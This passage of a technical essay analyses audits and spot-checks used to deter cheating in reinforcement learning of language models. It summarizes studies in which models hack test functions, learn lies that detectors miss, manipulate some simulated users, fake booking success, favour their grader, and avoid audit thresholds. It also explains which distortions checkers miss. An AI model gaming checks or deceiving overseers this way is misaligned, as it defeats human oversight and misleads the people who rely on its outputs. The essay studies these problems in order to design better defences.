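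Adaptive optimizers are harder to analyse. Adam, the most common one, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) gives a problem in which one step in three has a large gradient in the right direction and the other two have small gradients in the wrong one. The large gradient outweighs the other two together, so ordinary gradient descent finds the best point, but Adam scales the large gradient down so much that it settles on the worst point. The proof covers only some of Adam's settings. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) gives such examples for every setting, with the rare gradient only slightly more than twice the size of the common ones. It also extends the result to the optimizers AdamW and Muon and, for Adam,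 to large gradients that arrive at random.

These problems have a single parameter and were built to make the optimizer fail. A rough estimate of the effect on penalties can use the averaging settings 0.9 and 0.95, which Heilman and Mohanty list for GPT-3 and Llama 2. With these settings, one isolated gradient, however large, can move a parameter by a total of about 5.8 normal-sized steps. A larger F still has some effect, because it increases the divisor and so keeps ordinary updates small for longer, but the effect grows much less than in proportion to F.

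How rare flags are in the optimizer's updates depends on the batch. If a batch has 256 summaries with two distortions each and the trainer checks two of 40 claims from each, about 25 summaries per batch receive a flag. Every Adam update then includes penalties for common distortions. But a kind of distortion that occurs in only one summary per batch receives a flag about once in twenty batches.

### Reversing the reward for cheating

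Li and colleagues designed their audits around these properties of GRPO. Without the division, auditing whole groups instead of single responses changes only the noise if the audit probabilities and corrections stay the same. The trainer still has to decide which responses to audit and what reward to give when an audit finds cheating.

The new experiments trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems from LeetCode. The model could cheat by defining its own version of the function that runs the tests. The basic test used the response's own function if there was one and the problem's real tests otherwise, while the stronger check always used the real tests. A program earned a = 3.5 points if it passed the basic test and b = 0.5 if it failed. At the start of training, the model cheated in about a quarter of its responses. Training lasted 40 steps, each with 16 problems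 and 16 responses per problem.

Li and colleagues give an exposed cheat the *reflected penalty*, a reward of 2b − a, which is −2.5 here. In a group with four cheats and twelve failures, each cheat had an advantage of +1.68 before the audit and each failure had −0.56. The reflected penalty reverses the signs, giving each cheat −1.68 and each failure +0.56. If exposed cheats got the 0.5 points of an ordinary failure, every response in the group would have the same reward and every advantage would be zero. The audit would then remove the reward for cheating but wouldn't discourage it.

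The reward for exposed cheats affected the cheating rate even when the trainer audited every response that passed. With a reward of 0.5, the cheating rate in the last ten steps was 1.4%, 8.4% and 21.1% in three runs. With a reward of −2.5, it was zero in all three.

The reflected penalty deducts 2(a − b), twice the gain from cheating. The equivalent penalty for a spot-checked claim, with a perfect checker, is F = 2g/q, which is twice the threshold. A penalty exactly at the threshold cancels the average gain from distortion but doesn't train the model to stop.

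### Auditing groups with few passes

An undetected cheat gains most when few other responses in its group pass. With the division, a single pass among 16 responses has an advantage of +3.75, each of four passes has +1.68, and each of twelve has +0.56. Li and colleagues therefore audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until the budget runs out. They prove that, among schemes that choose whole groups by their number of passes and use a fixed correction, this one minimizes the expected advantage of cheating, provided an audit is worth no more in groups with more passes.

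The table shows the LeetCode results. The budget is the share of passing responses that the trainer audits, and the last column is the share of cheating responses in the last ten steps.

| Audited responses | Budget | Reward for an exposed cheat | Runs | Cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 1 | 53.4 |
| Random single responses | 0.33 | −2.5 | 3 | 45.6–55.8 |
| Random groups | 0.33 | −2.5 | 3 | 36.3–51.7 |
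| Groups with fewest passes | 0.33 | −2.5 | 3 | 0.0–0.2 |
| Groups with fewest passes | 0.2 | −2.5 | 2 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Groups with fewest passes | 0.1 | −2.5 | 2 | 40.2–45.0 |
| Groups with fewest passes | 0.1 | −11.5 | 1 | 7.9 |

When a third of the passes were audited, random audits barely slowed cheating, while auditing the groups with the fewest passes first nearly eliminated it within about ten steps. This second scheme also needed only about half as many audits, because fewer responses passed once cheating had declined. On new problems, models trained with random group audits cheated in 49% to 62% of responses, while those trained with the second scheme cheated in at most 0.3%.

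Choosing which groups to audit was not enough without the reflected penalty. When the trainer audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step but gave exposed cheats 0.5 points, cheating ended at 46.4%, slightly above the 42.5% for eight random groups. When exposed cheats received −2.5 points under the same selection rule, cheating fell to 0.04%. Each result comes from one run.

Li and colleagues repeated the main comparison once on Countdown-Code, the arithmetic task from earlier sections. They trained all the parameters of a 3-billion-parameter model with 32 problems per step, eight responses per problem and a budget of 0.28. A passing response earned 1.2 points, a well-formed failure 0.2 and an exposed cheat −0.8. With random groups, cheating ended at 50.1%, compared with 0.08% with the groups that had the fewest passes. Accuracy on new problems was also 5.3 percentage points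 lower with random groups.

For 39 runs, the researchers added up the advantages of the cheating responses under each auditing scheme before any audited training step. The sign of the total correctly predicted whether cheating would die out or persist in 33 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had registered a prediction beforehand. But a scheme designed to make the total as negative as possible did worse in training than the simpler rule, so the size of the total is a poor guide for choosing between schemes.

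### When a heavier penalty replaces checks

At a budget of 0.1, the audited groups were too few to outweigh the reward for undetected cheating. Li and colleagues then lowered the reward for an exposed cheat from −2.5 to −11.5. Cheating fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20 but rose to 10.2% in the last five steps. When they continued the run with a fresh optimizer, cheating reached 44.9% within ten steps.

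A different change worked with the same budget. The researchers calculated the advantages with and without the audit's results, then multiplied the difference by 3.1. They did this after dividing by the standard deviation, so the division didn't shrink the larger correction, and the final cheating rate was 0.04%. At a budget of 0.33, a reward of −0.25 for exposed cheats was enough to suppress cheating, although this penalty is much milder than −2.5. Both results come from single runs, but they fit the calculation for eight summaries, in which the division cancels the effect of a penalty's size but not the effect of the number of flagged groups.

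The same calculation helps explain why whole-group audits failed with a heavy penalty in the runs described earlier, while single-response audits sometimes worked. An audited cheat with a very low reward shrinks the advantages of the unaudited cheats in its group. Auditing the same number of responses one at a time spreads this effect over many groups, whereas whole-group audits have no effect on the groups they skip. Li and colleagues calculated the average of the cheats' total advantage divided by 16, for a group of 16 with eight cheats, two correct programs and a 40% chance of an audit. With a reward of −11.5 for exposed cheats, this average was −0.149 under single audits and +0.033 under whole-group audits. With a reward of zero, whole-group audits did slightly better, with an average of 0.116 compared with 0.132 under single audits.

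### The accuracy lost by unbiased corrections

Inverse-probability weighting produces the rare, large penalties that the division distorts. On Countdown-Code, an exposed cheat would receive −0.8 points under a full audit. With a budget of 0.28, its weighted reward is 1.2 − 2/0.28 = −5.94. If a group has four cheats and four failures and the audit exposes one cheat, the exposed response has an advantage of −2.42, while each undetected cheat has +0.59 and each failure has +0.17. Although the weighted reward is unbiased, the cheats' total advantage divided by eight, averaged over all possible draws, is +0.016, compared with −0.468 under a full audit, so nearly all the deterrence is lost.

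In training, the weighted penalty left cheating at 19.1% with the division and 0.8% without it. Cheating stayed below 1% in all three runs without the division, but those models solved fewer new problems than models trained with a full audit. The gap was 5.1 to 11.8 percentage points, calculated by subtracting the published differences for each run. The unbiased correction to the advantages of whole groups, discussed earlier, reduced the share of new problems solved by a similar amount.

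Part of the accuracy loss under the weighted penalty came from answers cut off at the length limit. Among complete answers, models trained with this penalty were still 4.5 to 5.9 points less accurate than those trained with audits of the groups with the fewest passes. On LeetCode, the group correction caused no detectable loss of accuracy, but accuracy there hardly changed even when cheating was widespread, so this result is weak evidence about the correction's effect.

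Leaving out the division did not cause the loss. On Countdown-Code, models trained with audits of the groups with the fewest passes were 4.5 to 11.1 points more accurate during training without the division, although they wrote longer responses. When penalties are moderate, dropping the division apparently does not destabilize the model.

### From programs to summaries

The limits on the advantage apply to any task, including summarization. When two of 40 claims are checked, a summary with two distortions is flagged at most about 10% of the time. On LeetCode, random audits with the division failed even when they covered a third of the passing responses. A spot-check reward that keeps the division will therefore probably fail against any distortion with a noticeable gain, and raising F will not fix this.

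Leaving out the division gives F its full effect, but the Countdown-Code results suggest that the noise could make the summaries worse in other ways. A trainer could instead apply the group correction to summaries. For one request in twenty, the checker verifies all 40 claims in each of the eight summaries. The trainer calculates the advantages with and without the resulting penalties, multiplies the difference by 20 and adds it to the advantages without penalties. This still averages 16 checked claims per request, the same as checking two per summary, but the checker reads each of the 20 sources once for all 320 claims instead of opening a source for each claim. The correction stays unbiased even with the division. But nobody has tested it on summarizers, and a factor of 20 would add much more noise than the factor of about 3.6 that reduced accuracy on Countdown-Code.

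The rule of auditing groups with few passes has no direct counterpart for summaries, because a reward model gives them scores rather than a pass or a fail. The reflected penalty also needs adapting. Training should make a cheating program less likely as a whole, but a summary with one distorted claim may contain 39 good ones. Because a single advantage applies to every token, reversing all of it would penalize the good writing too. The trainer should deduct only twice what the distorted claim gained, which varies with the kind of distortion. Even then, each flag pushes down the probability of the good claims in the same summary, and only many other groups can cancel this out.

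Li and colleagues' stronger check was a program that they treated as reliable and that was cheap enough to run on every response. A person checking claims against long documents makes mistakes and is too expensive to use on every response. With a false-flag rate of 0.02 and two claims drawn from each of eight honest summaries, 28% of groups contain at least one false flag. If the rewards before the penalty are nearly equal, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives one wrongly flagged summary an advantage of −2.47 even when the penalty F is small, so the trainer can't protect honest summaries by lowering F.

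Missed distortions cause the opposite problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that GRPO raises the probability of whatever answers a verifier accepts, including wrong ones. Li and colleagues likewise expect that a stronger check with blind spots would push the policy towards whatever it misses. For a summarizer, that would be distortions the checker reads and passes.

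## How the summarizer learns which content gets checked

A summarizer can learn to favour distortions that the checker passes even if it has no representation of a checker, because training responds to the average reward for a wording. That average depends on how often checkers check the wording and how often they flag it.

### The margin for each kind of content

Each kind of content has its own deterrence margin, the expected penalty for distorting a claim minus the gain from doing so:

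$$q\,(s-f)\,F - g .$$

As before, training makes distortion rarer where this margin is positive and more common where it is negative. Even if the trainer uses the same check probability and penalty for every claim, the detection rate s depends on the claim's content. The table uses q = 0.05, f = 0.02, g = 0.2 and F = 6.9, the threshold penalty for distortions that the checker recognizes 60% of the time.

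| Kind of claim | Detection rate (s) | Average penalty added by distorting | Margin | Distortion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 0.9 | 0.30 | +0.10 | rarer |
| Statements such as "most studies find" | 0.2 | 0.06 | −0.14 | more common |

A checker can compare a quotation with its source word for word. Checking a claim about what "most studies find" requires knowing what all 20 sources found, but the checker opens only one, which may well agree with the claim.

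Suppose the summarizer starts by distorting 10% of its quotations and 10% of its "most studies find" statements, with a separate parameter controlling each rate. If it follows the exact gradient, then by the time it distorts half of the "most studies find" statements, it distorts only about 5% of the quotations. In a summary with ten claims of each kind, distortions rise from 2 to about 5.5, but a full check would flag only about 1.8 claims instead of 1.5. A trainer who watches the flag rate would notice little, and the quotations would look better. The distortions are now concentrated in the kind of claim the checker is worst at catching, even though every claim had the same chance of being drawn.

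A penalty above 22 points would deter the second kind too, and the trainer could apply it only to such statements. But even within this kind, some distortions of "most studies find" are easier to recognize than others, and a policy that can tell them apart will move towards those that are harder to recognize. In a real model, though, the two kinds share parameters, so penalties for misquoting may make the model more careful in general. How finely a trained policy separates kinds of content would have to be tested.

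### Three things a policy can learn to predict

A policy can learn which claims checkers select. Even if the trainer draws claims uniformly, checkers may skip a claim whose source is paywalled, very long or in a language they don't read. The policy sees the same sources and can associate these features with fewer penalties. In the earlier example, where checkers gave up on half of the long documents, the margin for quotations from those documents would fall from +0.10 to −0.05, so the model would learn to misquote long documents while still quoting short ones accurately.

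People respond to predictable enforcement in much the same way. Under the American Clean Air Act, many monitors measured air quality only once every six days, on a schedule known in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou used satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. A summarizer isn't given a schedule of checks, but it can learn their pattern from rewards if the pattern depends on something in the request or the summary.

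A policy can also learn *which distortions a checker recognizes*, as the table showed. This requires no difference in selection at all.

Finally, the summarizer can learn *whether anyone ever checks this kind of summary*. A trainer might spot-check only requests in English, or leave out confidential documents. For requests that are never checked, q is zero and the margin is −g, so if the trainer still trains on them, the reward given without a check makes distortion more common there. After deployment the rewards stop, so a summarizer can treat unchecked requests differently only by using a distinction it learned in training.

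Truly random selection removes the first kind of prediction, provided that the draw covers every claim, happens after the text is final and always leads to a finished check. But the checkers still have the same blind spots, and the draw doesn't test summaries outside the pool. A trainer can fix the second problem by giving every kind of request a known probability of entering the pool, or by excluding requests that nobody can check from reinforcement learning. Blind spots are harder to fix because that requires better checkers.

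### Unchecked summaries recorded as clean

A trainer who uses past spot-checks to train a reward model can build the same fault into it. Suppose the records show only whether a claim received a flag. Claims that nobody checked have no flag, so they look clean. For claims with given features, let d be the share that are distorted. A model that learns to predict flags from these records will estimate

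$$q\,\big[\,d\,s + (1-d)\,f\,\big],$$

which is the chance of being caught, rather than d, the chance of being distorted.

If q is the same everywhere, the unchecked claims only shrink every estimate by the same factor, which the trainer can correct by dividing by q. Charles Elkan and Keith Noto described the general version of this correction in 2008, for data in which a random share of the positive examples have labels. When q varies, the ranking can be wrong. The table assumes s = 0.9 and f = 0.02.

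| Source of the claim | Check probability (q) | Distorted claims | Flagged, as a share of all claims | Flagged, as a share of checked claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freely available | 0.06 | 5% | 0.38% | 6.4% |
| Paywalled | 0.01 | 20% | 0.20% | 19.6% |

Claims from paywalled sources are four times as likely to be distorted as other claims, but a reward model trained on the records of all claims would rate them half as risky. A policy trained on that reward model would get higher rewards by relying on paywalled sources.

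Labels for whole summaries cause more trouble. Summary B, with two distortions among its 40 claims, would be labeled clean after 90% of its spot-checks. The reward model would train on many distorted summaries labeled "clean", even if someone had spot-checked every summary.

The trainer can fix this by recording each claim as "passed", "flagged" or "unchecked" and training the reward model only on the checked claims. If the chance of a check depended on something the reward model can't see, such as which checker was on duty, the trainer should also weight each checked claim by 1/q, where q is that claim's chance of being checked. Neither step provides labels for content that nobody ever checks.

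The repaired model still learns which errors the checker tends to miss. It would predict a 90% chance that a distorted quotation is flagged, but a 20% chance for a distorted claim about what "most studies find". To correct this, the trainer can have a more careful reader recheck a random sample of the claims, including those that passed, and train on that reader's verdicts.

### Learning to treat some users differently

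An early experiment showed how selective a policy can become. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Most of the experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In therapy-like conversations, only some simulated users approved when the chatbot encouraged a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. The chatbot received background information about each user that hinted at whether that user would approve.

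Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. It scored no worse on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training. A summarizer might similarly learn to distort summaries for a small class of requests where distortion raises its reward. Its overall error rate could stay low even if nearly every summary in that class misled readers.

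In another task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Ordinary training taught the chatbot to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers had a stronger model remove problematic conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped claiming success and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to recognize as deception. Other versions of the filter, including one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples, also gave mixed results across tasks. Mixing in general safety data barely improved the therapy chatbot's behavior, even when it made up three quarters of the training data.

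The chatbot's written reasoning seldom contained a plan to do harm. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and often justified deceiving users in the same way. Such reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, so it is weak evidence about intent, and the rewards are enough to explain the behaviour whether or not the chatbot meant harm.

Williams and colleagues expected paid annotators to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the person who will grade its answer. It can still learn what works on annotators in general. A secret random draw gives a summarizer's checkers the same limited protection. Because the study used simulated users, it does not show how often real people would give such exploitable feedback. It also did not vary how reliably a check recognized deception, though later experiments did.

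### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They trained a lie detector on a language model's internal activations and used it to help label the answers. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, an undetected lie 2 points, and a detected lie −1. They turned these values into simulated preferences between answers, trained a reward model on them, and used that reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO.

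The detector scored every answer, so q was 1 and the experiment isolates the effect of the detection rate. The trained policies were mostly honest at detection rates above about 90%. Below about 70%, more than 85% of their responses were deceptive, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of the lies.

The margin for an average lie makes this result more surprising. In the notation used here, g is 1 and F is 3, and truthful answers lost nothing when flagged, so the margin is 3s − 1. With a detection rate s of 57%, it is +0.71. A lie picked at random from the dataset was worth 0.29 points on average, compared with 1 point for the truth. But a policy trained with that detector lied in 93 of 100 sampled responses, because it learned to produce the lies that scored higher than the truth. A trainer who knows only the overall detection rate therefore can't conclude that a positive margin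 will keep the policy honest.

Results from another training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), support this explanation. DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers, without sampling new ones from the policy. Policies trained with DPO lied in fewer than 25% of responses at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO responds to how often the labels favour lies overall, but gets too little feedback on any one question to learn which lies go undetected. GRPO gets that feedback by comparing several answers to the same question.

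Cundy and Gleave also trained a second reward model directly on the point values and tested whether it could distinguish passed lies from flagged ones. It identified about 35% of the passed lies when the detection rate was 88%, and about 70% when the rate was 60% and it had more missed lies to learn from. The labels presented undetected lies as the best answers, which is close to what happens when unchecked claims are recorded as clean. Policies trained against this reward model needed a better detector to become honest. However, the share of lies jumped much more sharply than the reward model's ability to identify passed lies, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that this ability alone explains the jump.

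The penalty on drift from the starting model also affected how often the policy lied. At a detection rate of about 70%, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one let it rise to about 90%. At a detection rate of about 90%, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. A policy can therefore look honest because training has barely changed it, and the same reward may produce lies once the trainer optimizes harder.

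Many of the lies the detector missed still scored higher than truthful answers, but below the threshold for a flag. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, but it would also have flagged more truthful answers. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping some monitoring entirely out of training, so that it can show whether the policy has adapted to the checks.

### Larger models and unfamiliar data

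In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of up to 32 billion. They adjusted the drift penalty during training so that every policy moved about equally far from its starting point. With a detector that recognized 99% of the lies in the data, undetected lies fell from 34% of responses for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The decline was robust only when the detector recognized at least 80% of the lies.

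The reason for the decline matters if a trainer plans to optimize harder. At detection rates of 80% or less, larger reward models favoured undetected lies over truthful answers more strongly than smaller ones did. But larger models lied less before reinforcement learning began, which offset this preference. In most comparisons, the starting model's lying and the reward model's preference for undetected lies were about equally associated with the final rate of deception. The limit on drift kept policies near their more honest starting points. This limit was comparable to those in published training runs, but Hollinsworth and colleagues note that very aggressive training might move policies further from those starting points.

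Their detectors were also much less reliable when trained on other datasets. With thresholds set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on the same dataset flagged 0.3% of the honest Llama responses and 1.9% of the honest Qwen responses. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen, as Hollinsworth and colleagues report in a summary of the work. Even in the favourable case from the first table, false flags at the 43% rate would lower the margin for quotations from +0.10 to −0.04 (with s = 0.9 and f = 0.43), because honest quotations would lose almost half as much as distorted ones. A claim checker developed on news articles could have a similar problem with medical reviews, although nobody has measured this for spot-checked summarizers.

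Both studies trained their policies on a single dataset, in which every lie contradicted information in the conversation and every comparison paired a lie with a truthful answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested no reasoning models and ran few experiments at the largest size. They used the detector only to label data for the reward model, whereas a spot-check penalty enters the reward directly. A summary also mixes dozens of true and distorted claims, which makes it harder for training to single out the distortions that go undetected. This might slow the summarizer's shift towards those distortions, but it also makes the summarizer slower to learn honest habits.

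### Beliefs about the grader

A policy can learn which content gets checked from its history of rewards alone. A more capable model may also form beliefs about how someone will grade its answer, and act on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this *reward-seeking* and measure it by changing those beliefs. An honest summarizer and a reward-seeking one would write the same summaries wherever the checks work well, but would differ on requests where the model expects the checks to be weak or absent, including kinds of requests that never appeared in training.

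Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI used intermediate versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run for capabilities that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Both sets covered only what each party wanted, not how a model should behave. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it.

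| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also repeated the experiment with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. The influence of the grader's supposed preference grew during training, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, their influence changed much less. Training had apparently made the model more sensitive to its grader specifically rather than to authorities in general.

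Cheating during training had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models in coding environments that rewarded them for tampering with tests. On one measure of coding style, the average influence of the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Spot-checks that often reward undetected distortion might also make a summarizer more attentive to its grader, but no experiment has tested this.

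Reading the model's reasoning would not reliably expose the problem. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of their transcripts but ended with an action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So they took at least some of these actions without writing about the grader.

This evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The experiments varied the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards, but not its beliefs about whether anyone was checking. In a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues add that even a perfect grader would not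 determine how a model behaves when it isn't graded.

A trainer can partly test whether the summarizer has learned which content gets checked, even without knowing anything about the model's beliefs. Careful readers would fully check two random samples of summaries, one from kinds of requests that the spot-checks covered during training and one from kinds they left out. The second sample may contain more distortions because its requests are harder to summarize, so the readers should also check summaries of both kinds from the model before reinforcement learning. A wider gap between the samples after reinforcement learning would suggest that training had taught the model to treat the two kinds of requests differently. The trainer must keep the results out of the reward, or the model could adapt to this test too.

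## Random checks compared with targeted checks

A trainer who can make only two checks per summary has good reason to target them at suspicious claims. Suppose a summary has 40 claims, two of them distorted, and a program that uses little compute marks eight claims as suspicious, including both distorted ones. Checking a random claim finds a distortion 5% of the time, while checking a random suspicious claim finds one 25% of the time. Real selection rules are less precise. In the programming experiments by Li and colleagues, audits of the groups with the fewest passes exposed a cheat 55.4% to 62.5% of the time during the first five steps, compared with 43.9% to 45.9% for audits of random groups.

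Uniform random checks find fewer distortions than targeted checks, but the policy can't learn to make a check less likely by changing a claim's wording or position. It can still learn which distortions checkers miss, as policies trained against lie detectors did. Random checks also take the same amount of work throughout training, whereas targeted checks can take more if changes in the policy's writing make more claims look suspicious.

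### Auditing what the model calls important

Targeted checks can start with the most prominent or most confident claims, because readers rely on them most. If every flag carries the same penalty, the policy can lower its expected penalty by being accurate, but also by moving a claim out of the opening sentence or wording it less firmly.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this incentive in a related task. A model answers a question about an input with several parts, called factors, such as the paragraphs of a text or the numbers in an arithmetic problem. It then rates how much each factor influenced its answer, from 0 to 1. The true influence of factor j, $\Delta_j$, is the probability that the answer changes when a verifier replaces that factor. The verifier estimates $\Delta_j$ from n replacements, usually three,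 and deducts the squared difference between this estimate and the model's rating $p_j$.

The verifier can afford to audit only k factors. Under *proportional auditing*, it audits each factor with a probability proportional to the model's own rating. The model's expected score is then

$$U(p) = -\sum_j \frac{k\,p_j}{\sum_l p_l}\left[(p_j-\Delta_j)^2 + \frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}\right].$$

The last term is the variance of the verifier's estimate. A truthful rating removes the squared error but not this variance, so a truthful model still loses points on average for any factor that changes the answer only some of the time. A rating of zero avoids the audit and the loss, so a model that rates every factor at zero gets the highest possible score, which is 0.

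Adding a bonus $B$ for each audited factor creates the opposite problem. When the verifier audits a factor with no influence, the model receives $B - p_j^2$, so it gains by giving that factor any rating between zero and $\sqrt{B}$.

If the audit probabilities don't depend on the ratings, no rating can change the average loss from noise, and truthful ratings are the only best response. Zhang and colleagues also propose a compromise that spreads a share α of the budget evenly over all m factors and divides the rest according to the ratings:

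$$\sigma_j = \alpha\,\frac{k}{m} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{k\,p_j}{\sum_l p_l}.$$

The first term is a minimum audit probability that the model cannot lower. To test these rules, the researchers took 4,000 records of influence estimates from five commercial language models and calculated how a simulated agent would rate the factors to maximize its expected score.

| Audit rule | Truthful ratings (%) | Suppressed to zero (%) | Inflated (%) |
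|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 63.1 | 36.9 | 0 |
| Proportional with a bonus | 36.5 | 0.4 | 63.1 |
| Independent of the ratings | 100 | 0 | 0 |

With a 10% floor, about 98% of the ratings were truthful. Two other scoring formulas gave nearly the same result, so the problem comes from the audit rule, not the use of squared errors.

Proportional auditing may have worked even worse than the table suggests. The bonus led the agent to inflate its ratings for 63.1% of the factors, apparently all those with no influence. Under proportional auditing, the same percentage of its ratings counted as truthful. The agent therefore probably rated every factor at zero, which happened to be correct for those with no influence.

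How large the floor must be depends on the noise. The paper proves that truthful ratings beat a report of all zeros once the floor, α, exceeds a threshold. With five factors and three replacements each, the formula gives a threshold of about 8% if one factor always changes the answer, another changes it a third of the time, and the rest never do. The threshold rises to 45% if two factors each change the answer half the time and the others never do. A 10% floor probably worked so well because most factors in these records either always or never changed the answer.

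Zhang and colleagues also gave the five language models a menu of possible ratings. When the menu listed the expected reward for each option, the models overwhelmingly chose suppression under proportional auditing and truthful ratings under independent auditing. When it gave only the audit rule, they adapted much less. Repeated rounds with feedback shifted their choices in the predicted direction. None of these experiments trained a model, but the policy gradient follows the average reward even if the model never infers the rule.

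### Two claims of different prominence

The layout of a summary has a similar effect to importance ratings, which summaries lack. For example, a summary might make one claim in its opening sentence and another in a subordinate clause near the end. If the trainer checks one claim in every tenth summary, and chooses it uniformly, each claim has a 0.05 probability of being checked. If the trainer makes the opening claim four times as likely to be checked as the later one, the probabilities become 0.08 for the opening claim and 0.02 for the later one.

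The table assumes a penalty of 8 points, a detection rate of 0.6 and a false-flag rate of 0.02. Distorting a claim raises the reward model's score by 0.20 in the opening sentence and by 0.15 near the end.

| Checks | Position of the distortion | Check probability | Average penalty added | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Opening | 0.05 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Uniform | Near the end | 0.05 | 0.23 | −0.08 |
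| By prominence | Opening | 0.08 | 0.37 | −0.17 |
| By prominence | Near the end | 0.02 | 0.09 | +0.06 |

Uniform checks deter the model from distorting either the opening claim or the one near the end. Checks weighted by prominence deter it more strongly from distorting the opening claim, but let it gain by distorting the later one.

The model also moves accurate claims toward the end of the summary. False flags have the same effect here as estimation noise in the study, because even an honest statement loses reward on average when the trainer checks it. Suppose a true but surprising finding has a false-flag rate of 0.2. It loses an average of 0.128 points in the opening sentence and 0.032 near the end. If moving it lowers the cheap reward by less than 0.096 points, the model gains by putting it near the end. The summary is still accurate, but a reader may miss its most important claim.

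A 10% floor would not fix this example. It would raise the probability of a check near the end from 0.02 to only 0.023, but deterring the distortion there requires a probability of about 0.032, which would take a floor of 41%. The floor in the study mainly had to outweigh estimation noise, but here it must outweigh the reward gained from a distortion.

Dividing the penalty by the check probability works better. With a full-check penalty of 0.4, the penalty for a flag is 5 points in the opening sentence and 20 near the end. A distortion adds 0.23 points to the average penalty in either position, and moving an honest claim does not lower its average penalty. The check probability still needs a floor wherever it could otherwise fall to zero, as it did under proportional auditing.

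### Targeted audits of a chat model

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* compared random and targeted audits during training. For the targeted audits, the researchers scored each response with the usual reward model and with a second one built on a different language model. They audited a response whenever the first score exceeded the second by more than a fixed threshold. A gap that large suggests the response exploits a quirk of the first reward model. The threshold selected 5% of the starting model's responses, and the fine was the same as for random audits at 5%.

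| | Random, 5% | Targeted | Random, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses audited (%) | 5.0 | 8.2 | 20.0 |
| Fine | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Win rate | 0.709 | 0.731 | 0.714 |
| Gain in win rate per thousand audits | 0.0028 | 0.0026 | 0.0008 |
| Capture index | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Training with targeted audits gave a win rate 0.023 higher than training with random audits at 5% (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.053), so the difference could be due to chance. Targeting also required more audits over time. As the policy changed, the two reward models disagreed more often, and the share of audited responses rose from 5% to 8.2%. Over a full run, that is about 25,000 audits instead of 15,000. The gain per audit was therefore almost the same, and the paper concludes that random audits are as efficient as targeted ones.

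That conclusion may slightly underrate targeting, because each extra audit brought less improvement than the one before. Quadrupling the number of random audits raised the win rate by only 0.005, as the last column shows. Targeting did better than that with fewer than half as many audits. But the targeted audits carried a penalty four times as large, so this comparison can't separate the effect of selection from that of the penalty.

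The rule had a sharp threshold, so a response just below it faced no audit. Economists look for *bunching* around such thresholds, for example among taxpayers who report incomes just low enough to avoid a higher rate. The researchers applied the same test to responses sampled after step 100. They fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of gaps between the two scores, leaving out a narrow window below the threshold, then compared the number of responses in that window with the number the curve predicted.

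Under targeted audits, the window contained 3.7% more responses than the curve predicted (interval 0.1% to 7.5%). Under random audits, which have no threshold to avoid, the excess was 0.1%. The difference was 3.6%, but its interval (−0.2% to 7.6%) included zero, so this is weak evidence of evasion. Any evasion was small, since the share of audited responses rose during training.

A policy could avoid these audits by also scoring well on the second reward model, even if its responses were not good. In a separate condition without audits, the researchers rewarded each response with the lower of the two scores. The win rate was 0.614, compared with 0.666 for ordinary training on one reward model.

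### Why random audits failed on programming problems

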